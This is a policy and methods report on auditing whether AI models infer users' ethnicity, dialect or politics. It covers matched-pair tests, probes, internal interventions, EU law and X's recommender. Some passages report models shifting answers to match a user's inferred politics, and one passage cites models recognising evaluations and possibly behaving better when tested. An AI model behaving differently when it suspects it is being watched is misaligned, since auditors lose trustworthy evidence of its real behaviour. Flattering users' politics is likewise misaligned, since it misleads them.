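The alternative is for the law to apply once the company knows about the encoding. Explainability tools make this option attractive. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti argue that once a platform can identify which variables correspond to political opinion, it can no longer credibly claim ignorance.

If only actual knowledge counts, however, the safest policy for a company is not to test its models. A firm that carefully tested its model and found a gender direction would have legal duties that a competitor with an identical but untested model would not. Knowledge is also hard to define. Every large developer knows from recent studies that language models can encode gender, but an employer can't tell from this whether the agent it bought uses gender to rank applicants for a particular job.

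A duty to test would stop companies from benefiting by not knowing what their models infer. The law could treat a company as knowing whatever a reasonable test would have found. The provider, which has access to the model's internal state, could run the more demanding tests, and the deployer could run simpler ones. Testing for ethnicity or politics generally requires data on those traits, which is awkward for a privacy law. Article 4a of the AI Act already makes an exception for correcting bias, so the EU has partly accepted the principle of using such data for testing.

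A rule should apply when a model uses the inference above some minimum in a decision that matters, because that test depends on how the applicant is treated. The company's knowledge is better suited to deciding how severely to punish it. An employer whose agent marked down Tamil speakers would then have to correct the rankings even if it didn't know this was happening, and would face a larger fine if it had seen the test results and carried on.

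## Can an inference be detected from a model's behaviour?

A rule that applies when a model uses an inference in a decision needs a test that detects that use. Regulators, journalists and employers usually can't look inside the models they want to check, so they have to rely on the models' outputs. They can ask a model to state a person's trait, or run a matched-pair test, which changes only a cue about the person and compares the outputs.

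### Asking for the trait

The tester gives the system text a person wrote, such as a résumé or chat messages, and asks it to name the trait or place the person on a scale. As in the capability test described earlier, the answers count as evidence of an inference only to the extent that they are more accurate than always guessing the most common answer.

Users can also judge the answers themselves. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), a chatbot described participants' political views based on their earlier conversations with it, and the participants rated each description for accuracy. In one sample response, the chatbot inferred a "practical, centrist mindset" from a user's interest in health and evidence. In another, it declined to guess because the user had never mentioned politics. Such ratings are an imprecise measure, since many people would accept "pragmatic"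 as a description of their politics.

If a system correctly names a user's trait when asked, this shows that it can infer the trait on request, but not that the inference affects anything else it writes. A refusal or a wrong answer shows even less, because the system may still have inferred the trait. The models that Neplenbroek and colleagues tested almost never named a user's ethnicity when asked, even when a probe could detect it.

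### Changing only the cue

For the employer's agent in version (c), a matched-pair test could go like this:

1. Take a realistic résumé and make two copies that differ in one line, such as whether the applicant speaks Tamil or Mandarin.
2. Give each copy to the agent in a new session, so that nothing carries over.
3. Do the same with many other résumés, and run each copy several times, because a model can answer the same prompt differently.
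4. Have someone who can't see the cue score the answers, and count refusals as results.
5. Compare the gap between the two versions with the gap between repeated runs of the same version.

If the gap between versions is clearly larger than chance variation would produce, the cue affects the answer. A matched-pair test can therefore show that the agent uses the cue, which asking it for the trait can't do, because that only tests whether it is able to infer the trait. Even then, the agent might react to the word "Tamil" without inferring anything about ethnicity.

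### Dialect as the cue

Since about 1960, sociolinguists have played people recordings in two dialects or languages and asked them to judge the speakers, a technique called the matched guise. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues adapted it to text in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024). They used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into standard American English. For example, "I be so happy when I wake up" became "I am so happy when I wake up". They put each version into a prompt such as "A person who says … tends to be" and recorded the probability the model assigned to various next words.

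For each word, a tester can then calculate

association = average of log [ P(word | African American English) / P(word | standard English) ]

If a model gives "lazy" a probability of 2% after the African American English version and 1% after the other, that pair contributes log 2, or about 0.69, to the average. A positive average means the model associates the word more with African American English.

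Hofmann and colleagues tested 12 models, the newest of which was GPT-4. The words the models associated most strongly with African American English included "lazy", "dirty" and "ignorant". The models also matched its speakers with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, they chose conviction in 68.7% of cases for African American English and 62.1% for standard English. In murder cases, they chose the death penalty 27.7% of the time for African American English and 22.8% for standard English.

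When the researchers asked directly about African Americans, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 produced only positive words, such as "brilliant". Training on human feedback seems to have caused much of this contrast. On a scale from −2 to 2, the favourability of the words given in answer to direct questions rose from −0.22 in GPT-3, which had no such training, to 1.05 in GPT-3.5. The favourability of the words associated with the dialect stayed at about −1.1. An auditor who relied on direct questions would have concluded that the training had fixed the problem.

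The researchers also tested whether a general bias against dialects, or against any departure from standard English, explained the results, and found that neither did. That makes a racial stereotype a more likely explanation, though a model could still associate the dialect with "lazy" without first inferring the speaker's race.

Dialect bias persists in later models. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) used the same tweets with Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-V3 and a small OpenAI model. The models rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. On average, they rated the Standard English versions more favourably, and the gap usually grew when a model saw both versions together. In DeepSeek-V3, the average effect was about 50% larger when the versions were shown together. Some other versions of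 Llama did not show a consistent increase.

This matters for hiring because an agent that picks five people from two hundred compares them with one another, so a test that gives it one résumé at a time may understate the bias. Fine-tuning can widen the difference between separate and side-by-side tests. When Kondapally and colleagues trained Llama to give both versions of a tweet the same score, some gaps narrowed for tweets presented separately, but they didn't narrow consistently for tweets presented side by side.

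Dialect affects current systems less uniformly. Tonneau and colleagues found that dialect changed GPT-5.2's advice more often than names did, but the changes sometimes favoured Black users.

In *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, a study of housing judgements in American and Nigerian varieties of English, Abdullah and Orji (2026) warn that audits of generated text alone can miss covert bias. Suppose the probability of "reliable" falls from 60% to 55% when the dialect changes. A model that always writes its most probable word will write "reliable" both times. A tester would need the probabilities to see the change, and a chat window doesn't show them.

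### ChatGPT and inferred politics

Dialect tests use a single short text. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) instead asked whether political opinions that ChatGPT has stored about a user change its answers in later chats. They tested a version that ran on GPT-4o.

The researchers invented two users, each with four opinions, on guns, abortion, vaccination and diversity programmes. One set of opinions was typical of Republican voters and the other of Democratic voters, but neither mentioned a party. They entered the opinions in two ways, through custom instructions, a text box that ChatGPT takes into account in every conversation, and through the memory feature, which saves details from earlier chats. A third user had no stored opinions. Using three new accounts, they then asked eight questions in fresh chats, such as how to improve America and what role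 immigration plays in a country's identity.

Some answers differed in ways that fit the users' politics. When asked how to improve America, ChatGPT suggested finishing border barriers and adopting merit-based immigration to the Republican-leaning user with custom instructions, and electoral reform and clean energy to the Democratic-leaning one. Neither user had mentioned immigration, elections or energy. ChatGPT brought up border security again when the Republican-leaning user asked how to improve the world. Answers about recent science and the effects of climate change barely differed, and the choice of news stories had no clear link to the user's politics.

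The researchers also measured how many words two answers shared, as a fraction of all the different words in the two combined. The two Republican versions, one using memory and the other custom instructions, had an average overlap of 0.23, the lowest of all ten pairs and slightly below their overlap with the Democratic versions (0.24 to 0.25). If politics had strongly shaped the wording, the two Republican versions should have resembled each other more. Either the effect was inconsistent or word overlap is a poor way to detect it.

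A bigger weakness is that Karadal and Keküllüoğlu mostly collected one answer per condition and ran no significance tests. When they asked for news on two different days, the same user got mostly different stories, so ChatGPT's answers vary a lot by chance. Chance is unlikely to explain the repeated advice about borders, but it could explain many of the finer differences in wording. The study shows that stored opinions can shape answers on other subjects, but not how often they do.

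### Political tests on newer systems

In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) combined both kinds of test in a much larger experiment, with 7,500 conversations across six systems, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3. In the abortion conversations, a scripted user revealed a view on abortion over several messages, asked whether abortion should be legal, and pressed twice for a direct answer. The user then asked the system to place them on a scale from 0 (conservative) to 10 (liberal), and then asked about gun control, which had not come up before.

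All six systems placed the more liberal users closer to the liberal end, so all of them could infer users' politics, but they differed greatly in how they used that ability. GPT-5.5 took a position on abortion in 93% of its answers, which averaged 8.40 for strongly liberal users and 4.82 for strongly conservative ones, where 10 means legal in all cases. Google's Gemma 4 refused to take a position in all 900 of its answers. However, its replies before the direct question had leaned towards strongly liberal users by up to two points, which a test that scored only the final answers would have missed.

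Claude took a position in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users, but refused 97% of the time with everyone else. An auditor who discarded refusals, or counted them as neutral answers, would have missed most of that difference.

The abortion results aren't evidence of inference, because the users had stated their views on abortion. The gun question is a better test, and only Grok's answers to it followed the user's politics. But the question came after the system had placed the user on the scale, and this written estimate of the user's politics may have influenced its answer. It would be safer to ask for the trait and test for its use in separate conversations.

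Testers also need to choose their baseline carefully, because a model may infer who is asking even when the prompt doesn't say. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) tested six models on standard political questionnaires, varying only how the person asking described themselves. Without any description, the models sided with Democrats on 70–77% of the most partisan questions. This fell to 14–43% when the person claimed to be a conservative Republican. When the person claimed to be a progressive Democrat, the answers stayed much closer to those given without a description.

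One explanation is that the models had already assumed a left-leaning questioner. When the researchers asked them who was probably asking, the models named a researcher, pollster or academic in 94% of their answers. The researchers caution that such answers may not reflect what drives a model's behaviour. Still, a prompt with no cue isn't necessarily neutral, so comparing two cues is better than comparing one cue with none.

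### How many conversations does a test need?

Suppose the employer's agent recommends an interview for 30% of résumés that list Tamil and 36% of otherwise identical ones that list Mandarin. Testers usually accept a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no real difference, and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one (80% "power"). If each group contains different résumés, the number of conversations per group is

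n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power. With p₁ = 0.30 and p₂ = 0.36, this gives 7.84 × (0.2100 + 0.2304) / 0.0036, or about 960 conversations per group and 1,920 in all.

Smaller differences take far more conversations to detect. A rise from 30% to 33% takes about 3,760 per group. Timoneda used 50 for each combination of system, topic and user. With groups of that size, a simple comparison of two groups would reliably detect a rise from 30% only if it reached about 57%. That was enough to detect gaps as large as Claude's, and his main analyses combined several groups to gain precision. A law that sets a minimum effect therefore also determines how many conversations are needed to check compliance.

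Pairing can reduce the cost. If each résumé appears in both versions, the number of pairs is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (D − 0.06²) / 0.06²

where D is the share of pairs in which the two versions get different answers. Say the agent recommends only the Mandarin version in 8% of pairs and only the Tamil version in 2%. Then D is 0.10, and about 210 pairs are enough, or 420 conversations.

Pairing helps when the rest of the résumé mostly determines the answer, because strong applicants get an interview in either version and weak ones in neither. It doesn't help if the agent's answers are mostly random. If the two answers in a pair are unrelated, D is 0.444 and the formula gives 960 pairs.

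Testing many traits further increases the number of conversations needed. With 20 independent comparisons at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by 20 and test each trait at 0.25%, which raises the critical value from 1.96 to 3.02. Each trait then needs about 1,830 conversations per group, or about 400 pairs if D is 0.10. Testing all 20 traits would take roughly 73,000 conversations without pairing and 16,000 with it.

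### What these tests can miss

A cue may change the answer for a legitimate reason. Speaking Tamil is a qualification for a job with Tamil-speaking customers, and a chatbot should give different advice about a medicine to someone who mentions that she is pregnant. Testers can avoid some of these cases by choosing questions whose answers shouldn't depend on the cue. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) included factual questions of this kind, and found that answers varied with how the user wrote in every area it studied, including medical advice and eligibility for government benefits. For many other questions, someone has to judge which differences are acceptable, since this can't be determined statistically.

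Finding no effect from one cue is weak evidence about other cues, as Tonneau and colleagues' results for first names and dialect showed. Averages can also hide differences. If a cue raises half of the scores by one point and lowers the other half by one, the average change is zero. Kondapally and colleagues therefore also measured the average size of the gap, ignoring its direction. But random variation alone makes that measure positive, so a tester has to compare it with the gap between two runs of the same text.

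A chatbot's memory makes real users hard to imitate. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu repeated their invented users' opinions up to ten times without getting ChatGPT to save any of them. They then argued for abortion rights as the Democratic-leaning user, and ChatGPT saved that view after eight messages. It saved the same user's views on diversity programmes and guns after one plain statement each, and the view on vaccination after a short discussion. For the other user, ChatGPT saved nothing after 20 messages against diversity programmes and 10 about vaccination, and the researchers finally told it outright to remember those views. The two users' histories therefore differed in more than their politics, and giving each user just four saved opinions took considerable work. A real user may have years of chats and a connected e-mail account, with clues to a trait throughout, so changing only that trait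 would mean rewriting thousands of messages consistently.

Large tests tend to avoid this difficulty by leaving memory out. Timoneda accessed the commercial models through the providers' developer interfaces, which let a program run thousands of conversations but don't reproduce all the information a consumer app has about its user.

Providers also update their models, sometimes without notice, so a result may not hold for the next version. Timoneda found that Grok 3 adapted its answers on abortion to both liberal and conservative users, while Grok 4.3 adapted them only to conservatives. An update during a study can also look like an effect of the cue. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu noticed that one account got plainer formatting than the others, and suspected that OpenAI was introducing a new style to some accounts before others.

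Models also increasingly recognise tests. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. A model that suspects it is being tested for bias may be more careful than it is with real users.

### Sampling real use

A partial remedy is to start from real conversations. An auditor could randomly sample users who consent, take a question each of them asked, and run it again with one cue changed. The wording, topics and stored memories would then be real, which would also make the test harder for a model to recognise.

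If a trait shows up in too many places to change, the auditor could ask the same question several times with the system's memory of the user switched on and several times with it off. Comparing the answers would show how much the stored information affects them, though not which trait is responsible. If the answers hardly change, a more detailed test would find little.

Comparing the answers that different groups of users received is a less reliable way to detect an inference. Women and men may get different career advice because they ask different questions, and an auditor would have to separate the effect of those questions from any effect of the model's inference.

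Real conversations contain sensitive data, and people who consent to share them may differ from those who don't, as with the left-leaning volunteers in the study of X's recommender. An agent's work is hard to repeat safely if it involves sending e-mails or rejecting applicants, so the auditor would need a copy of the system that can't act on the outside world. Usually only the provider or the deployer can supply one. Outsiders can collect conversations that users donate, but they can't rerun them on a model the provider has since replaced.

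## Can an inference be detected inside a model?

A matched-pair test can show that listing Tamil as a language lowers an applicant's rank, but not whether the model inferred ethnicity from it. A tester who can read the model's internal numbers can look for that inference directly. She then has to show that it affects the ranking, which is much harder than finding it.

### How a probe works

Each layer of a language model turns every word of a résumé into a long list of numbers. To build a probe, the tester collects these lists from the résumés of people who have stated their ethnicity, and usually fits a logistic regression that predicts ethnicity from them. The regression gives each number a weight and turns the weighted total into a probability that the applicant belongs to a given group. The tester fits the weights on some of the résumés and measures accuracy on the rest.

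A probe's accuracy is hard to interpret, though, because the probe itself learns. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, pointed out that if the model's internal numbers preserve the whole input, a flexible enough probe with enough data can learn any task from them. High accuracy may then reflect what the probe learned rather than anything the model did.

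Their remedy is a control task, in which the correct labels are random. They studied probes that sort words into 45 categories, such as noun and verb, using the internal numbers of an early language model called ELMo. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random category and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can only get these labels right by memorising which word goes with which category. A probe's "selectivity" is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

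| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes look equally good on the real task, but the large network can learn meaningless labels almost as well. Which layer of ELMo looked best also depended on whether the probes were judged by accuracy or selectivity. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on the first layer (97.2%, against 96.6% on the second) but more selective on the second (31.4, against 26.0 on the first).

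Two papers raise objections to control tasks. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) challenges the practice of penalising probes for memorising, and argues that complex probes give a better idea of what information is there. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on a control task dropped substantially when the researchers replaced the trained model with a random one, so this accuracy depends on the model as well as the probe. The first objection matters less for a law about inferences, because the résumé already contains the information and the question is whether the model has made it easier to read. The second means that selectivity is a useful warning sign but not an exact measurement.

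For the employer's agent in version (c), the tester could flip a coin to assign label A or B to each hobby on the résumés, then give every applicant the label for their hobby. If a probe predicts gender with 90% accuracy and the coin-flip labels with 88%, it has mostly memorised which label goes with each hobby.

If most applicants for a nursing job are women, a probe can predict gender fairly well by recognising the job. A different control would account for this by shuffling the gender labels among applicants for the same job, which leaves each job's share of women unchanged. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a similar control for models' reasoning, where a state's position in a chain of steps could reveal the answer. It shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, and all 50 of its main probes outperformed this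 control.

### 360 probes and 18 false alarms

A tester rarely knows which layer to examine. Testing for nine traits in each of 40 layers takes 360 probes, and even if the model encodes none of the traits, a 5% significance level will produce about 18 false positives. These will tend to appear in consecutive layers, because neighbouring layers hold similar numbers, and several positive results in a row look more convincing than one.

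Suppose the tester has 200 résumés for checking each probe, half of them from women. A single probe needs an accuracy of about 56% to pass a 5% test. If she divides the 5% by 360, the number of probes, the required accuracy rises to about 63%. This correction is stricter than necessary when the probes overlap. She could instead shuffle the labels, train all 360 probes on them, record the best accuracy, and repeat this a thousand times. A real probe then has to beat the best accuracy that 360 probes would reach by chance. Or she could use half of the résumés to choose the trait and layer, then test only that probe on the other half.

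### Swapping the internal signal

A probe that passes these checks shows that a trait can be decoded from the model's internal signals. To find out whether the model uses that information, the tester has to change the signal for the trait and see whether the output changes.

Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, did this with film recommendations. They tested Llama 3, Mistral, Phi-4 and two sizes of Qwen3, all open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. GPT-4o wrote 50 matched sets of dialogues in which a user chats for five turns on fixed topics and then asks for five films. In one version, each of the user's messages contains a cue to a group, such as a mention of a Kwanzaa celebration, but the dialogue never names the group. In another, each message contains neutral filler instead. The nine groups were Black, Asian and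 white; male and female; and child, adolescent, adult and older adult.

To locate the layers that carry a cue's effect, the researchers ran the neutral dialogue but replaced one layer's numbers, at the last position before the answer, with those from the cued dialogue. They then measured how close the model's predictions for the next word came to the cued ones:

share recovered = 1 − distance(swapped, cued) / distance(neutral, cued)

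If the neutral and cued predictions differ by 0.20 and the swap at one layer reduces the difference to 0.05, the swap recovers 75% of the effect. The swap copies everything that differs between the two dialogues, including their subject matter, so it shows where the cue's effect passes through the model but not that the model has inferred an ethnicity or an age from the cue.

### Film recommendations in five models

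For each pair of dialogues, Yan and colleagues then measured the size of the internal difference in the ten layers that recovered the most:

signal = length of (cued numbers − neutral numbers) / length of the numbers for the film request alone

They compared this with two measures of how much the recommendations changed: the difference between the plot summaries of the recommended films, and the increase in the share of films that GPT-4o labelled as associated with the group. A human who relabelled 90 films agreed with GPT-4o on 93% of the labels for race, 83% for gender and 63% for age.

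The cues changed the recommendations in 31 of the 45 combinations of model and condition. A change counted if either of two measures passed an uncorrected 5% test. Chance alone would produce four or five false alarms in 90 such tests, so most of the 31 changes are probably real. Cues that the user was Black or a child had an effect in all five models, while cues that the user was white had no effect in any of them. Perhaps the models already respond to the neutral dialogues as they would to a white user.

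Where the recommendations changed most, larger internal signals generally went with larger changes. In the Black condition, the correlations ranged from 0.49 to 0.82 for plots and from 0.72 to 0.85 for the share of associated films. The highest correlation in the study was 0.87, for Asian cues and plots in Llama. In the white condition, no correlation exceeded 0.34.

The signal would still be an unreliable detector. Cues that the user was an adult changed the recommendations in Phi-4 and the larger Qwen3, but the correlations in those models were close to zero. In Llama, the correlation for female cues and associated titles was 0.66 for films, but −0.10 for articles and 0.17 for books.

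When a dialogue contained cues to two traits, the plots moved 28% to 38% less than the sum of the two separate effects. So an auditor who tests race and gender separately can't predict the effect for Black women by adding the two results.

### Removing the signal

The strongest test in the study removes a trait's direction from the model's numbers while it answers. The researchers averaged the internal differences for a trait over many dialogues, took out the part shared with the other trait in the dialogue, and scaled the result to length 1. With this direction v, the model's numbers h become

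h′ = h − α (v · h) v

Setting α = 1 removes the component along v, whereas α = 5 reverses its direction and makes it four times as large as it was originally.

The best results came from pushing hard in dialogues that contained cues to two traits. In Mistral, pushing against gender lowered the share of gender-associated films by 17 percentage points and left the share of race-associated films almost unchanged. In the smaller Qwen3, pushing against race lowered the share of race-associated films by 13 points in dialogues that also contained age cues. Scores on general-knowledge tests fell by at most 2.8 points.

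The share of associated films fell significantly in only seven of the 18 combinations of model and traits tested, even at the best strength for each. In three of those seven, the share of films associated with the other trait stayed the same. In Qwen3's dialogues with race and age cues, the share of age-associated films fell by 10 points along with the share of race-associated ones.

At α = 1, the share fell significantly in only three of the 18, by between 1 and 6 points. Mistral's 17-point drop shrank to less than one point. Random pushes as large as the hard ones also changed the plots, but they did not reproduce the drop in race-associated films in Qwen3. The evidence that a model depends on a direction is therefore stronger for race in Qwen3 than for gender in Mistral, even though the drop in Qwen3 was smaller.

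The researchers also compared removal with telling the model to ignore demographics. By the plot measure, removal worked up to nine times as well in Qwen3, and the instruction sometimes made the results worse in Mistral. But in Llama, the instruction lowered the share of gender- and age-associated films by 5 to 8 points, while removal did not lower it.

These results don't show whether the models infer who the user is. Someone who mentions Kwanzaa may get films about Black culture because the model infers their race or just because the subjects are related, and Yan and colleagues say that their design can't separate the two explanations. One of their extra checks gives weak evidence of inference. When they computed the race direction from dialogues that state the user's race outright, removing it also weakened the effect of the indirect cues on plots in all three models they tried. So the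 cues and the explicit statements have something in common inside the model. However, stating a race could also make the model draw on related subjects, and this check again used the most effective strength.

Not every effect is worth removing, either. Suggesting children's films to a user who seems to be a child is sensible.

### What erasure guarantees

Yan and colleagues did not check whether a probe could still read the trait after removing its direction. Erasure methods address this with a mathematical guarantee. The best known is LEACE (Belrose and colleagues, 2023). The tester fits it once on labelled examples and can then apply it to people whose traits she doesn't know.

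The method changes the internal numbers as little as possible while making their covariance with the trait zero. For a yes-or-no trait, this means both groups have the same average on every number. A linear probe trained in the standard way then does no better than giving everyone the same probability.

Other methods may still recover the erased trait. Suppose that after erasure one internal number is always 0 for men, and for women it is 1 in three quarters of cases and −3 in the rest. Both averages are 0, so the guarantee holds, but checking whether the number is zero separates women from men perfectly. Even sorting people by the number puts a randomly chosen woman above a randomly chosen man 75% of the time. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes the general point that a linear score can still separate groups in a ranking when their averages are equal, which matters to an employer drawing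 up a shortlist.

The same paper distinguishes a guarantee that holds for everyone together from one that holds within each category of the task. For example, a number could be 1 for qualified women and unqualified men, and −1 for qualified men and unqualified women. If all four groups are equally large, women and men have the same average, but the number reveals the gender of every qualified applicant.

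Erasure is thus more useful as a test than as proof of compliance. If the agent's rankings change after a tester erases ethnicity, and change much less after she alters the numbers at random by the same amount, the rankings probably depended on information linked to ethnicity. If the rankings don't change, the later layers may still be using ethnicity, because they are nonlinear and can pick up information that a linear probe misses.

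### Showing users the model's picture of them

Probes can also show people what a model encodes about them. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024), Chen, Wu and colleagues gave a chatbot a panel that used probes to show users how the model represented their age, gender, education and social class. Users could change these representations, and the chatbot's answers changed accordingly.

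This resembles the GDPR's rights to see and correct personal data, applied to something that nobody had written down. But a panel that displays "low income" turns a latent inference into an overt one. The panel may also show the probe's own guess rather than the model's inference, since Garg found that a program that sees only the text can predict these four traits almost as well as probes do.

Later work, including Neplenbroek and colleagues', has focused on changing the model's internal representations without involving the user. Yan and colleagues cite a hiring study by Karvonen and Marks (2025), in which neutralising the directions that represent applicants' traits reduced bias more than anti-bias prompts did. That approach suits version (c) better than a panel does, because applicants never see the agent.

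### Who supplies the labels?

Training a probe for ethnicity requires knowing the ethnicity of at least a few hundred people. If a group makes up 2% of applicants, finding 100 of its members means asking roughly 5,000 applicants. A law that relied on such probes to protect people from inferences about their ethnicity would therefore require companies to collect that information.

Article 4a of the AI Act, the exception for bias testing, permits some of this. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), the exception used to cover only high-risk systems and now extends to the providers and deployers of all AI systems and models. The Commission had wanted to relax the standard from "strictly necessary" to merely necessary, but Parliament and the Council restored the stricter wording. According to the National Law Review, the EU's data protection authorities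 had recommended the stricter wording in January 2026.

ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* (2026) describes critics' fear that the wider scope will make a narrow exception routine across many kinds of system. It also gives the case in favour, that bias occurs outside high-risk systems too and deployers often see it more clearly than providers. For example, an employer knows whom it rejected, but the company that trained the model does not.

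The conditions that the European Parliament and Council set in the amending regulation cause three difficulties for anyone testing for inferences.

- The exception is for detecting and correcting bias. A test of whether an agent marks down Tamil speakers qualifies, but a search for political opinions that affect nobody's treatment might not.
- Other parties may not receive or access the sensitive data. An outside auditor would probably have to check the company's method and results without seeing the labels.
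- The duty to delete the data afterwards doesn't mention a probe trained on them, which can go on revealing the trait in new applicants.

The article also allows testing but does not require it, at least outside high-risk systems, so a company that would rather not know the results can choose not to test.

Synthetic dialogues like those of Yan and colleagues avoid the problem because they involve no real person's traits. If such data are good enough for the purpose, Article 4a doesn't allow the company to use real people's sensitive data. But a probe trained on obvious, invented cues may fail on real applicants.

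The studies of X used members of parliament, whose politics are public, to find out what its numerical scales represent. A regulator could do the same with a recommender's internal numbers to detect inferences about political opinions, without labeling ordinary users. Politicians are more partisan than most people, so the regulator would need to check the result on some volunteers. Applying the scale to every account would amount to inferring everyone's politics, so publishing only totals would be safer. The method works less well for health or sexual orientation, because few people have made their status public and those who have may be unusual.

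### What regulators can demand

The 2026 amendments gave the EU's AI Office powers over AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, with some exceptions, and over those that are part of a very large online platform or search engine. The Office can order a company to provide access to its AI systems and explain them. It can also inspect premises, copy records, question staff, require the company to keep data, and appoint outside experts. A company that doesn't comply can face daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover.

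The text of these powers doesn't mention a model's internal numbers, but "access to" a system is broad enough to include them. So the AI Office could probably run probes and removal tests itself, if it has staff who know how.

In version (c), who may look inside depends on who built the agent. If the company behind the model also sells the hiring agent, the AI Office supervises that company, while the employer remains under national authorities. If a separate vendor built the agent on someone else's model, the vendor comes under national authorities too. The Act then requires the model's supplier to agree in writing what technical access a high-risk system's provider needs. Until that agreement exists, the vendor may be unable to see inside the model.

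Bodies that enforce discrimination law have weaker powers. Under Article 77 they can obtain information and documents through the national authority, which must ask the company for them if necessary. This helps an equality body read a bias test that someone has already carried out, but doesn't give it access to the model.

The Digital Services Act covers platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. According to Bekavac and Mayer, regulators can demand an explanation of how a platform's recommender works, and approved researchers can get non-public data to study systemic risks. The law neither names source code nor excludes it. Getting access can also be slow, even when the law provides for it. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for three breaches, one of which concerned researchers' access to data.

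### What source code reveals about X

X has voluntarily published much of its recommender's code, which makes it a good test of how useful such access is. The release that Bekavac and Mayer audited has about 615,000 lines. Starting from the finished timeline, they traced each decision back through the code until it depended on something outside the release. They also checked whether anything still calls each component, because otherwise they would have mistaken 36 leftover settings from 2023 for parts of the current system.

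The audit found an overt political inference. X's language model, Grok, can attach 13 labels and scores to each post, including one for whether the post leans left, right or neither. According to a comment in the code, this label is only for metrics and doesn't affect recommendations. No filter or ranking step in the released code uses the label, which is consistent with the comment.

But the code can also log how many left, right and neutral posts each viewer received, along with their user ID. These counts can hint at a viewer's politics, since someone who received 90 right-leaning posts out of 100 is probably not a socialist. Both the Grok labels and the logging are off by default, and the release doesn't show how X has set them in production or whether advertising or other systems use the logs. To find out, an investigator would need the live settings, a sample of stored labels, and a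 list of the services that read the logs.

An auditor can learn much less about latent inferences from source code, because a model learns them from data and stores them in its parameters. X's code sorts some 20 million accounts into 145,000 communities, but the release doesn't show what each community represents. Some may well be political. The release also omits the trained ranking models and sets the 30 weights that combine their predictions to zero by default. Someone who has the code but not the trained models can see where a latent inference might enter the ranking, but can't probe the models to detect it.

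Grok may also label the same post differently if an auditor runs it again, so X would need to keep the original outputs for anyone to check them later. The audit did not cover the rewritten version of the recommender that X published in January 2026.

### An order for the checks

It makes sense to start with the checks that need the least access and the least sensitive data. If a regulator tests a wide range of cues and finds no effect on the agent's output, it has little reason to demand the model's internal numbers under a rule about using inferences.

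| Step | Access needed | What a positive result proves |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Change one cue and compare the outputs | Many runs of the system | The cue affects the result |
| 2. Read the code, live settings and logs | The company's records | The system creates, stores or uses an explicit label for the trait |
| 3. Train probes, with control tasks, a text-only comparison and fresh test data | Internal numbers and labelled examples | The trait is decodable, and easier to read than from the text |
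| 4. Swap internal numbers between cued and neutral runs | Ability to change internal numbers | The cue's effect passes through that layer |
| 5. Remove a direction learned from explicit statements of the trait, and compare with random changes of equal size | As in step 4 | The result depends on something the cue shares with the stated trait |
| 6. Repeat steps 1 and 5 with different cues and with real cases | As in steps 1 and 4, plus consent or a legal basis | The finding doesn't depend on one word or on invented examples |

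Suppose the agent recommends interviews for 30% of résumés that list Tamil and 36% of those that list Mandarin. Suppose also that removing the ethnicity direction narrows the gap from 6 percentage points to 2, while random changes of the same size leave it at 6, and that the agent still ranks applicants by their qualifications as well as before. About 4 of the 6 points then depend on that direction, and a regulator could compare those 4 points with any minimum effect the law sets. The other 2 may come from the word "Tamil" itself, or from traces of ethnicity that the removal missed.

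## Which rules still work for general-purpose models and agents?

Before anyone runs these checks, some rule has to cover the agent. The employer in version (c) can move its agent in or out of a rule's scope without buying a new system. Imagine that it makes six changes over two years:

1. The model that ranks applicants also writes job advertisements and answers questions from staff.
2. Managers who want a new judgement about applicants type a sentence, where they once had to order a purpose-built classifier.
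3. A vendor fine-tunes the model, which means training it further, on records of past hires, and then distils it into a smaller one.
4. The agent keeps a memory of earlier applicants and conversations.
5. The agent gets tools to search the web, buy data and send e-mails.
6. Four agents share the work.

The table shows how each kind of trigger copes.

| Change | Technique | Capability (compute) | Inference | Use |
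|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, many tasks | Weak: a recipe and a rejection involve the same technique | Holds for the model's maker, but ignores the task | Holds, but someone has to check task by task | Holds if the law covers products with no single purpose |
| Plain-language instructions | Weak: the technique stays the same | Weak: a new instruction needs no training | Strong: the instruction often names the conclusion | Holds if the rule binds the employer as well as the provider |
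| Fine-tuning and distillation | Holds: both are machine learning | Weak: the smaller copy can fall below the threshold | Holds, but earlier test results may no longer apply | Holds, but responsibility may move to the vendor |
| Long-term memory | No change | Weak: memory adds no training compute | Holds for stored notes; hard to check for traits spread over many chats | Weak: facts from one use affect another |
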